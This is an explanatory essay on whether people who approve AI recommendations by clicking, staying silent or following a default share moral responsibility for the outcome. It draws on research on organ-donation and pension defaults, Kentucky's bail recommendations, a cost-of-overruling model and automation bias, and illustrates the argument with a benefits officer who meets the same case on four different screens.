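# Approving an AI Recommendation: Defaults and Moral Responsibility

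## Background: defaults, approvals and the conditions of responsibility

Many AI systems recommend decisions, such as whether a bank should reject a loan, a clinic should admit a patient or a court should release a defendant before trial. In most such settings, a person still makes the final decision. One common reason for this is that if the decision turns out badly, someone who could have prevented it should be held responsible. Yet a person who accepts a recommendation, perhaps with one click or by doing nothing, seems to be doing something different from a person who makes the same decision alone. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have all studied whether that difference matters, and much of their work predates the AI systems that now make the question pressing.

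### Defaults, recommendations and approvals

A default is the option that takes effect, or is already selected, if a person does nothing to change it. Organ donation is the usual example. Some countries treat citizens as non-donors until they register, and others treat them as donors until they opt out, so the status of people who never think about it depends on where they live. Making an option the default generally raises the share of people who end up with it. A person or organisation, the default-setter, chooses the default and how the form or screen presents it. The alternative is to ask for an active choice, in which no option is pre-selected, as on a ballot paper with empty boxes.

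A recommendation is an AI system's statement of what should be done. People often confuse it with a prediction, which is a statement of what will happen. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and her case, bail decisions in Kentucky, shows the difference. Judges there decided whether to set money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to get out of jail. Before June 2011, they could see an algorithm's prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, which placed each case at low, moderate or high risk, but they received no recommendation. In June 2011, a new policy recommended setting no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation did not change. The policy's drafters could have limited the recommendation to low-risk defendants,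 and moderate-risk defendants would then have lost the lenient recommendation even though their predictions were the same. A recommendation can therefore be bad even when the prediction behind it is accurate, because it also depends on a value judgement, made here by the policy's drafters, about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

A recommendation need not be a default. A screen can display the AI system's advice next to three empty boxes. The advice turns into a default when the screen ticks one of the boxes in advance, or when the recommended action goes ahead unless somebody objects. (The line is less clean in people's heads: McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, suggest that a decision-maker may treat even a plain recommendation as a default that is costly to leave.)

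The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accompany the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and sort the outputs of AI systems into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A recommendation may be a potential decision, such as a candidate to hire, which people will then evaluate. If the system applies it automatically, it becomes a decision, which the Commission defines as involving no human intervention. A recommendation that takes effect automatically, but only after a person has had some hours to stop it, fits neither category neatly.

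Approval is the click, signature or silence by which a person lets a recommendation take effect. It includes both endorsement, where the person judges the recommendation to be right, and acquiescence, where the person has formed no view of its merits. An observer who sees only the click cannot tell endorsement from acquiescence. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

### What "responsible" can mean

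Suppose an AI system that checks claims for a benefits office recommends stopping one man's benefit because of undeclared earnings. The system has confused him with another man of the same name, who earned the money. Page one of the file lists the earnings, and page two gives the earner's date of birth, which does not match the claimant's. The benefits officer handling the case does not look at page two, and the benefit stops. Is she responsible?

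Whether someone who approves an AI recommendation is morally responsible depends on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart that includes most of the distinctions needed here.

Causal responsibility is the simplest sense, and it has nothing to do with merit. An encyclopedia entry titled *Responsibility* illustrates it with the question of which meteorological phenomena are responsible for humid summer weather. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor was a cause of the event, not the only cause or the most important one. By that standard, the faulty match, the engineers who built the matching software and the manager who bought it can all be causes of the stopped benefit. It is harder than it looks to decide whether the officer was also a cause if all she did was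 let the stop go through.

Moral responsibility, in the sense that matters for blame, means deserving blame for something bad or credit for something good. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for being morally responsible at all. A competent adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not deserve blame if they had no reason to expect it.

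Answerability means owing an explanation. Porter and colleagues argue that if an event came about through someone's voluntary agency, it is reasonable to ask that person for their reasons. In their account, blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. So the officer can be answerable without being blameworthy, because she may have a good answer, such as that someone had removed page two from the file before it reached her. Philosophers use "answerability" in several conflicting technical senses, but the ordinary sense is enough for this case: the claimant's sister rings the office and is entitled to hear why the money stopped.

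Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction, either punishment or an order to pay compensation. Its conditions vary with the area of law. In common-law countries, a crime generally requires both the prohibited conduct and a mental element such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. The civil wrong of negligence requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Someone who did nothing blameworthy can also be liable. Under vicarious liability, one party, typically an employer, is liable in civil law for the wrongs of another, such as an employee, so a court might order the benefits office to pay for an officer's negligence even if nobody else there had opened the file. Conversely, plenty of blameworthy carelessness breaks no law.

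A fifth use of the word, role responsibility, underlies several of these senses. It refers to the duties attached to a position. The officer's position includes checking recommendations, but a cleaner who happened to see the case on her screen would not have that duty. Porter and colleagues add a test that is easy to forget when designing such a job: the holder must be able to perform the duty in practice, given their abilities and the support they have. Their example of a duty that fails the test is expecting a human driver to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

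### Control and knowledge

On the usual view, the officer deserves blame only if she can understand the considerations that bear on her actions and can direct her own behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds this view at the core of Hart's work and traces it back at least to Aristotle. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply much the same two conditions to people who oversee AI systems.

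Under the control condition, people are responsible for an outcome only if their own decision could have affected it. Someone acting under hypnosis fails this condition, and arguably so does someone whose only choices make no difference. In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants monitored a delivery drone and had seven seconds to choose an action in an emergency. For some participants, the software had greyed out five of the six actions. They could still reject everything, but that could not get the drone out of trouble. The researchers call such an option a pseudo-choice, and its presence on the screen does not prove that a participant had control.

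Philosophers disagree about how much control responsibility requires. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who is considering some action, and a second man, Black, who wants him to do it and will interfere with his deliberation if he shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers and acts for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, and many philosophers have concluded that responsibility depends on how an action actually came about and whether the person guided it. Others reply that if Black can be certain in advance what Jones will do, something must already have settled it, and whether Jones is responsible under those conditions is the point in dispute. The benefits officer's case does not depend on who is right, because she has a real alternative. If she reads page two and acts on it, the claimant keeps his money.

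The knowledge condition requires that a responsible person knew, or should have known, what they were bringing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John had no way of knowing this would happen, it seems wrong to blame him. The entry distinguishes four things he might need to be aware of: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences will be, and what else he could do. Each has a counterpart in the benefits office. For example, an officer who thinks of herself as clearing a queue may be only dimly aware that she is cutting off somebody's income.

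"Should have known" is the difficult part. Suppose John had thrown away the instruction booklet or ignored a sign above the button reading "Caution: activates treadmill". Most philosophers would then say that his ignorance is his own fault and excuses him only partly or not at all. Page two plays the same role for the officer as the sign does for John.

Michael Zimmerman made a serious argument against this in 1997. The officer did not know about the mix-up, so she is to blame for the stopped benefit only if she is to blame for not knowing. She did not know because she did not turn the page. But by the same rule, she is to blame for not turning it only if she was aware at the time that leaving it unturned was wrong. If the thought never crossed her mind, any blame must come from an earlier lapse, which raises the same question. The argument ends up excusing nearly everyone who does wrong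 without realising it, and its critics take this as a reason to reject it. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, whatever the babysitter was thinking at the time, and on Zimmerman's view a person could escape blame by avoiding any thought about whether an act is wrong.

The critics have the stronger argument when the person's job is to check. Negligence law compares people's conduct with what a reasonable person in the same role would have done, and someone who accepts a job reviewing files can hardly excuse herself by saying that it did not occur to her to look at them. Still, Zimmerman's argument explains why it matters whether anything on the officer's screen would have made her think of looking.

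### One officer, four screens

Now hold the case fixed and change only the screen. The file is the same, the officer has the authority to stop the benefit, continue it or ask the claimant for evidence, and she has time to read two pages. She meets the case in one of four ways:

- Screen A: the stop takes effect at 5 p.m. unless the officer objects.
- Screen B: "Approve" is pre-selected, and one click confirms it.
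- Screen C: the AI system's recommendation appears above three options, stop, continue and ask for evidence, all of them unselected.
- Screen D: the officer records her own decision first, and the recommendation appears only afterwards.

Suppose she never reaches page two on any of the screens. On screen A she does nothing before 5 p.m. On screen B she clicks. On screen C she reads the recommendation and selects "stop". On screen D she reads page one, sees undeclared earnings and records "stop", which then turns out to match the system's recommendation.

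Engineers have long ranked arrangements like these. A scale of "levels of automation" on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, ranks them by how much the computer does, starting with a computer that offers no help. At level 4 the computer recommends one way to do the task, which is close to screen C. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, as on screen B. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the recommendation before it proceeds, as on screen A. Screen D has no obvious place on the scale, which doesn't account for whether the person decides before or after seeing the computer's output.

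The screens also differ in what happens if the officer falls ill and never returns to her desk. On A, the claimant loses his benefit. On B, C and D, the case waits and the payments continue. Screens A and B both contain a default, but only the default on A can take effect without any action from her.

In each case, the claimant loses the same money because of the same mix-up, and reading the same unread page would have prevented the loss. On screen A the officer did not touch the case, while on screen D she made the decision before seeing any recommendation. Does her responsibility differ between the screens? If so, does the difference lie in her share in causing the loss, the blame she deserves, the explanation she owes the claimant, or what a court could order?

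## How strongly defaults move choices, and why

Research on defaults suggests that which box comes ticked often affects what people choose, so the benefits officer may not decide the same way on all four screens. The size of the effect depends on whether one counts what people sign up for or what happens afterwards.

### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that they would not be organ donors unless they opted in, and another that they would be donors unless they opted out. A third group had to choose with no default. Changing the default took one mouse click. In the opt-in group 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default.

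The third figure is often left out of retellings, but it bears on whether accepting a default differs from choosing unprompted. Making people donors by default produced almost the same rate of agreement as asking them, while making them non-donors by default roughly halved it. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 articles and found hints of the reverse pattern in the studies that tested all three arrangements. In those studies, active choices tended to fall closer to the default that the designers were trying to replace than to the one they favoured. A default may therefore do more than save people the trouble of stating a choice they would have made anyway.

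Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Where citizens had to opt in, the share who counted as consenting ran from about 4% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands, and the Dutch figure had not moved after a campaign that mailed more than 12 million letters. Where citizens had to opt out, the share ran from 86% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria. These are startling numbers, but the two groups of countries were counting different things. An opt-in rate counts people who did something, while an opt-out rate counts everyone who did nothing, including people who had never heard of the law. (Whether doing nothing can express consent is a separate question.)

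The other founding study concerns 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers run. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company that began to enrol new employees automatically. Participation rose sharply, and many of the new employees kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination that few employees hired earlier had chosen. Participation may have risen because people already wanted to join and no longer had to fill in a form. It is harder to explain the second finding by what employees already wanted, because if the default combination had suited many people, more of the earlier employees who filled in the form would have chosen it.

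### Pooled estimates and the dispute over publication bias

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, uptake of an option was 0.68 standard deviations higher when people had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the difference was about 27 percentage points. The analysis left out comparisons with active choice, so its average measures the difference between opt-out and opt-in and cannot show how far either one moves people from what they would choose without a default.

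Effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two went in the opposite direction. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so a designer who adds a default to a form has little idea what effect it will have there. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and seemed to work less well in environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this may be because people hold firmer views about the environment.

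Averages like this can mislead if studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Adjusting for the missing results raised their estimate to 0.80, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary so widely. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options and incentives alone, and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction for publication bias, and the estimate fell to nearly zero (0.04).

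Defaults were one of many kinds of nudge in that dataset, and Maier and colleagues noted that some nudges could work even if the average one did not. The published average for defaults may well be too high. But selective publication is much less likely to explain the whole effect, since the effect also appears in company payrolls and national registries, where changing the default alters most people's status at once.

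### What happens after the form

A default can change what a record contains without changing much else. In retirement saving, people automatically enrolled at a low contribution rate may stay at it even though they would have chosen a higher one. Madrian and Shea simulated this and reported, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), that automatic enrolment might lower total 401(k) savings after only a few years, compared with plans that require an active decision. Later work has been only slightly more favourable to automatic enrolment. In 2024 James Choi and colleagues analysed nine 401(k) plans, accounting for employees who change jobs and withdraw their money, and estimated a long-run gain of 0.6% of income.

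The gap between registrations and results is larger for organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein found that consent rates differed by some 60 percentage points between defaults, but they estimated that presumed consent raised actual donation by only 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. A registered donor may die in circumstances that rule out donation, relatives may object, or the hospital may lack the staff to act in time. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review, concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and recommends that governments invest in the infrastructure for procuring and transplanting organs.

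More recent studies ask whether opt-out laws also discourage living donors, who give a kidney or part of a liver. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, compared 26 countries between 2002 and 2022:

| Transplants per million people | Opt-out countries | Opt-in countries |
|---|---|---|
| From deceased donors | 56.28 | 49.42 |
| From living donors | 6.12 | 12.94 |
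| Total | 62.41 | 62.36 |

The totals are almost identical. But countries did not adopt these laws at random. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries have Catholic majorities, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries, and all five common-law countries in the sample are opt-in. Apparent effects of the laws may therefore come from other differences between the countries.

*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) used a better method, following six countries that switched to opt-out and comparing them with 18 that stayed with opt-in. After the switch, deceased donors rose by 7% relative to the comparison group, an increase that chance could explain. Living donors fell by 29%, which was statistically significant. This fall is the most worrying finding about organ-donation defaults so far, but it relies on countries that switched during the pandemic. England,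 the Netherlands and Scotland all switched between May 2020 and March 2021, and they are the only three of the six where the fall is significant individually. If the pandemic disrupted living donation more in those three than in the comparison countries, some of the estimated fall would be due to the pandemic rather than the law.

The two teams also disagree about who becomes less willing to donate. In Felder and Abbasi's model, it is the patient's relatives, because they see less need to give up a kidney when one from a deceased donor is likely to arrive. Güntürkün and colleagues surveyed 435 people in Germany, which is opt-in, and Austria, which is opt-out. Austrians were less willing than Germans to donate to a friend or a stranger, but just as willing to donate to close family. The researchers suggest that people under an opt-out law come to believe the organ shortage is over.

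If a citizen stays silent about organ donation, relatives, doctors and surgeons still make decisions before any transplant, and each of those decisions can undo the effect of the default. On screen A, the payment stops at 5 p.m. if the officer does nothing, with no further decision by anyone.

### Effort, implied endorsement and the reference point

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. Each involves a different state of mind, so whether a person who stays has decided anything depends on which reason applies.

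The simplest explanation is effort. Keeping the default takes none, while leaving it can mean filling in a form, making a phone call or spending an unpleasant quarter of an hour thinking about death. Felder and Abbasi use a simple model of this from earlier work by Abadie and Gay. Let *v* be how much better a person likes being an organ donor than not being one, which is negative for those who would rather not, and let *c* be how much trouble it is to declare a preference. Under opt-in, only people with *v* greater than *c* register, and under opt-out, only people with *v* below −*c* object. Everyone between −*c* and *c* stays with the default. If declaring a preference is as much trouble as losing $20, someone who would pay $15 to be a donor is not one under opt-in, and someone who would pay $15 not to be a donor is one under opt-out.

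On this account, staying with a default shows at most that the person did not mind it enough to take the trouble to leave. It may not show even that, since the model assumes that people know what the default is. Staying is also weaker evidence when *c* is higher. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. After that change, not opting out was weaker evidence that a person was willing to donate.

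Effort cannot be the whole story, because defaults still work when leaving them takes one click. A second reason is implied endorsement: people take the default as advice. Madrian and Shea concluded that employees had read the company's default fund partly as a recommendation about how to invest. Somebody who stays for this reason has made a judgement, but it is a judgement about the default-setter and not about the option. That can be perfectly sensible. A new employee who knows nothing about funds may do well to rely on a pensions department that does. The trouble comes when the default-setter meant no such thing, and chose the fund because it was cheap to administer or unlikely to attract a lawsuit. Then the employee is following advice that nobody gave. (An AI recommendation at least makes the endorsement explicit.)

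The third reason is the reference point. People compare other options with the one they seem to have already, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. For example, a tenant might be offered an energy-efficient dishwasher for an extra $5 a month. If the standard machine is the default, the $5 feels like a loss and the better dishwasher like a gain. If the efficient machine is the default, giving it up feels like the loss and saving $5 like the gain. According to query theory, one account of how this works, people look first for reasons to keep the default and only then for reasons to leave it, and they give more weight to the reasons they find first.

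A tenant who has compared the options on a landlord's form, reached a view and can defend it has made a decision by any ordinary test. Yet the same tenant, with the same tastes and budget, might have reached the opposite view just as sincerely if the landlord had made the other option the default. This makes it harder to distinguish deciding from going along with a default.

There is little evidence on which mechanism matters most. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how likely each default in their collection was to trigger each mechanism. Defaults that seemed to carry an endorsement, or to represent the status quo, had larger effects, while ease made no measurable difference. But the coders were guessing at the psychology from descriptions of the experiments, and few of those experiments varied how hard it was to leave the default. In ordinary life that difficulty varies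 a great deal, as the Chilean example shows, so the null result for ease is weak evidence about forms that are a nuisance to change.

### What weakens a default

Telling people how a default influenced them failed to counter its effect in a series of experiments by Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), reported in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*. In one, they offered 210 people on a university campus free hot chocolate. A sign told some customers that the drink came with whipped cream, and others that it came without, unless they said otherwise. Everyone took cream when it was the default, and 6% did when it was not. When a second sign explained the default and what it was meant to achieve, the figures were 90% and 2%, so the gap between the two defaults hardly narrowed.

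People may not care enough about whipped cream to resist a default, so other experiments used hypothetical choices with higher stakes. Participants chose among 14 upgrades for an apartment, each of which added to the rent. In one version, the landlord admitted to wanting a tax break. Participants thought worse of this landlord than of one who wanted to help the environment, and they chose somewhat fewer upgrades, but the default moved them just as much. This is evidence against implied endorsement as a complete explanation, since people should give less weight to advice from someone with a selfish motive. Lemken's review also found transparent defaults about as effective as hidden ones.

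Making people think about both options did reduce the default's effect. Before choosing, some participants wrote down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. Among those who had only read the disclosure, the opt-out group chose 8.46 upgrades on average and the opt-in group 4.07. Among those who also wrote the notes, the opt-out group chose 7.65 and the opt-in group 5.27. This small task cut the gap by nearly half, from 4.39 upgrades to 2.38. A further experiment found that the notes worked when people wrote them before choosing and did much less when they wrote them afterwards. That fits query theory, because by then people have already done their lopsided search for reasons.

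The evidence on time alone is mixed. Steffel and colleagues made some participants wait at least 60 seconds before choosing, and this did not weaken the default. But in *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found across four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, that defaults had a clear advantage when people had little time and a trivial one or none when they had longer. These results may both hold if extra time weakens defaults mainly for people who would otherwise be rushed. Participants in the apartment experiment were already taking about three and a half minutes, and the compulsory wait added only half a minute.

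Expecting to have to explain a choice also seems to help. In *Consumer Choice of Default Options Under Accountability and Disclosure*, an honours thesis at the University of Technology Sydney, Morris (2017) asked 458 students to choose between two investment strategies for a workplace pension. The strategies had the same average return, but one was riskier. Half the students learned that they might have to justify their choice to the research team. The experiment also varied which strategy was the default and whether a note drew attention to it. The table gives the share who chose the low-risk strategy.

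| | Low-risk strategy was the default | High-risk strategy was the default |
|---|---|---|
| Low accountability, no disclosure | 55.6% | 34.8% |
| Low accountability, disclosure | 64.0% | 44.8% |
| High accountability, no disclosure | 39.3% | 33.3% |
| High accountability, disclosure | 36.4% | 40.7% |

Under low accountability, the default shifted choices by about 20 percentage points, with or without disclosure. Under high accountability, Morris found no significant effect. Disclosure may even have backfired slightly, in that students who received it were more inclined to think the employer wanted them to take the default.

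If this result holds up, it matters for responsibility because expecting to be asked for reasons changed how people chose. People usually have to answer for a decision only after they have made it, as when the claimant's sister rings the office. But this was a single student experiment, and its eight groups of 55 to 60 people were too small to rule out a modest default effect under high accountability. The instruction also made students feel only slightly more accountable, 4.87 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale, so the size of its effect on their choices is surprising.

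Accountability helped the students act on their own preferences, but it did not make them better investors. Among students who said they liked risk and faced the low-risk default, 62% of the accountable ones switched to the riskier strategy, compared with 40% of the others. Both strategies had the same average return, so the textbook answer was the safer one, but accountable students were no more likely to pick it.

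## Why people go along with an AI recommendation

In Morris's pension experiment, the default had less influence on students who expected to justify their choice. But those students had no advice they could cite. A judge or benefits officer who follows an AI recommendation can cite it as a reason, while one who rejects it and turns out to be wrong has to explain why. So where an AI system gives advice, expecting to answer for a decision may make people more likely to accept the default.

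### The cost of overruling

Economists usually assume that a recommendation affects a decision by changing what the decision-maker believes. McLaughlin and Spiess add that it may change what she stands to lose. In their main example, a judge either jails a defendant before trial, which they call the safe option, or releases the defendant, the risky one. The judge's loss is *c*₁ if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble and *c*₂ if she releases someone who misses court or commits a crime. Correct decisions carry no loss.

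An algorithm then recommends one option or the other. If the judge overrules it and is wrong, she suffers an extra loss, *D*₁ for a mistaken jailing and *D*₂ for a mistaken release. Unlike *c*₁ and *c*₂, this extra loss falls on the judge alone. The table shows her loss from each mistake, with *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 3, *D*₁ = 1 and *D*₂ = 2 as example values.

| Mistake | No recommendation | "Jail" recommended | "Release" recommended |
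|---|---|---|---|
| Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble | *c*₁ = 1 | *c*₁ = 1 | *c*₁ + *D*₁ = 2 |
| Releasing someone who misses court or commits a crime | *c*₂ = 3 | *c*₂ + *D*₂ = 5 | *c*₂ = 3 |

Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the probability that the defendant will cause trouble if released. Without a recommendation, releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *c*₂ and jailing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. She releases the defendant if the first cost is no larger than the second, that is, if *p* is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). The same calculation for the other two columns of the table gives two more thresholds.

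| Recommendation | She releases if *p* is at most | Example | If *p* is 20% | If *p* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) | 1/4 = 0.25 | Release | Jail |
| "Jail" | *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *D*₂) | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | Jail | Jail |
| "Release" | (*c*₁ + *D*₁)/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *D*₁) | 2/5 = 0.40 | Release | Release |

A judge who puts the risk at 20% would release the defendant if left to herself, but jails them if the algorithm recommends jail. At 30% she would choose jail on her own, but a recommendation to release changes her decision. Both figures are her final estimates of the risk, made after taking the recommendation into account. She may sensibly have raised her estimate on hearing "jail", for example, since a recommendation normally carries some information. Only the downside of overruling the algorithm can therefore explain why her decisions change.

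The judge who jails at 20% fits neither of the usual descriptions of an approval. She is not acquiescing, because she has formed a view of the merits, and she is not endorsing the recommendation, because it is wrong by the standard she would use alone. She knows what she is doing and could do otherwise, so she meets the knowledge and control conditions more clearly than the benefits officer who never turned to page two.

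McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the extra loss. One is institutional. A doctor whose patient comes to harm may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is harder if the doctor ignored an algorithm's advice. A manager who hires someone the algorithm rejected will have more to explain if the new employee performs badly. The other source is loss aversion, with the recommended action as the reference point. If the judge feels losses λ times as strongly as gains, then *D*₁ is (λ − 1) × *c*₁ and *D*₂ is (λ − 1) × *c*₂. In the example, *D*₂ would be 3 for a judge who feels losses twice as strongly, and a recommendation to jail would lower her threshold to 1/7, or about 14%.

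The institutional consequences of the two kinds of mistake are probably unequal. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who commits a crime, but when she jails one who would have behaved, nobody finds out. *D*₂ should therefore be large and *D*₁ small in most courts.

The model also implies that the penalty for wrongly overruling the algorithm matters most in hard cases. The judge incurs it only if she is wrong, so she can ignore it when she is certain. As the penalty grows, she overrules the algorithm only when she is nearly sure it is wrong, and anything she learned in the courtroom that leaves her less sure goes unused. A recommendation can then produce worse decisions than no recommendation. (McLaughlin and Spiess propose that algorithms give no recommendation in some doubtful cases.) If overruling is a burden even when it is correct, for example because it takes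 an hour of paperwork, a person may follow a recommendation she knows to be wrong, provided that the mistake is less of a burden to her than the paperwork.

### Kentucky's judges before and after June 2011

Kentucky's bail reform comes close to a test of the model in real courts. Each defendant received a risk score between 0 and 24, and an official told the judge over the phone whether it was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then decided on bail within minutes. From June 8, 2011, state law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. They made up about 90% of cases, but judges had previously set no money bail in only 32%. Judges could easily overrule the recommendation, since they had to give a reason but "flight risk" was enough.

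The risk levels were already available, so this recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only for the predictions they convey. Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases with two designs. The first compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Lenient decisions in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a base of 31%, or by about 50%.

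The second design focused on defendants near the cut-off. After the law took effect, those scoring just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those scoring 14. Some of this gap had other causes, since the official described the first group as "moderate" and the second as "high", and the second was more likely to have felony convictions. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants scoring 14 got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

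The new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been responding to a prediction they had not used before. That makes 50% an upper bound on the effect of the recommendation itself. To estimate how often judges had already used the predictions, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label shifted decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives an effect of 30% to 40% for marginal cases.

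The recommendation changed decisions even in cases where the label "low risk" can have added little information. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%. Albright also cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues of criminal sentences where somebody had miscalculated the term recommended by official guidelines. These errors affected the sentences whether the recommended term was too high or too low.

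Albright argues that judges followed the recommendation because it reduced their liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can pass some of the blame to the legislature. Judges in New York have similarly told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the state's bail reform law forced them to.

Here the judge expects less blame for following the advice, which differs a little from a cost of overruling, where she expects extra blame for departing from it. In the worked example, *D*₁ = 1 raised the threshold for release from 0.25 to 0.40. Suppose instead that *D*₁ is zero, but the legislature takes half the blame for a bad release, so that *c*₂ falls from 3 to 1.5. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + 1.5), which is also 0.40. Bail records alone cannot separate the two explanations, but Albright's seems more likely in Kentucky, because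 nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved, and so judges had little to fear from wrongly overruling a recommendation to release. The distinction matters for responsibility because a judge who expects less blame for following the advice is counting on someone else to answer for part of what she does.

Neither explanation is proven. Albright's results are evidence against the idea that judges merely learned a prediction, but they do not directly measure what judges feared. Since the recommendation came from a statute, some judges may have deferred to it because they thought elected lawmakers were entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. That would be a respectable reason, unrelated to protecting themselves. Judges also still set money bail in about half of the cases where the statute recommended against it, so they were far from following the recommendation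 automatically.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before judges faced a competitive partisan election, they became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The shift is hard to explain by judges' beliefs about the algorithm, because it does not become more accurate in the weeks before an election. Fear of blame easily explains the shift, though some of that fear may have had nothing to do with the algorithm, since any release that goes wrong is more embarrassing during a campaign.

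### When deferring is reasonable

All this makes following a recommendation look like a failure of nerve. But McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge reads the evidence correctly, and real judges often don't. In another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to highly salient events. (One example of such an event, which Albright mentions, is the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, after which judges became harsher.)

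For most of these judges, making it harder to overrule the recommendation might have improved decisions by discouraging bad overrides. It could also help where judges and policymakers disagree about which mistakes are worse. Kentucky's legislators evidently thought judges were jailing too many people, so from their point of view a recommendation that pulled judges towards release was working as intended.

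A judge who knows that her overrides tend to be mistakes therefore has a good reason to follow the algorithm when she has only a hunch. She is judging by the algorithm's record and her own, much as a patient does when deciding to trust a surgeon. But few judges can know whether their overrides tend to be mistakes, because courts rarely tell them how those overrides turned out, and the 10% who do well would be wrong to defer. A good record is also a weak reason to defer when there is specific evidence of an error, such as the date of birth on page two of the benefits file. Even an officer whose past overrides were mostly mistakes should act on that evidence, because the system's being right 99 times out of 100 is no reason to think that two different dates of birth belong to one man.

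### Automation bias

The model takes a person's information as given, so it can explain why someone overrides her own judgement but not why the officer left page two unread. Psychologists studied this problem in pilots decades ago. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator study in which an engine caught fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the other one. Of the pilots who used this checklist, 75% followed the advice, even though cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

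Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite signs that it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak when people never consult easily available contrary evidence, and strong when they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. The officer shows the weak form, which the researchers associate with negligence. They see the strong form as surrendering judgement to a system the person trusts too much. The judge who jails at 20% risk shows neither form, because she trusts her own estimate but is afraid to act on it.

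They also exclude mistakes by people whose workload leaves no reasonable chance to check. That seems right, and it means that leaving the same page unread can reflect badly on one officer but not on a colleague with three times as many files. People can also rely on algorithms too little. In what psychologists call algorithm aversion, people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake reject its later advice even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are.

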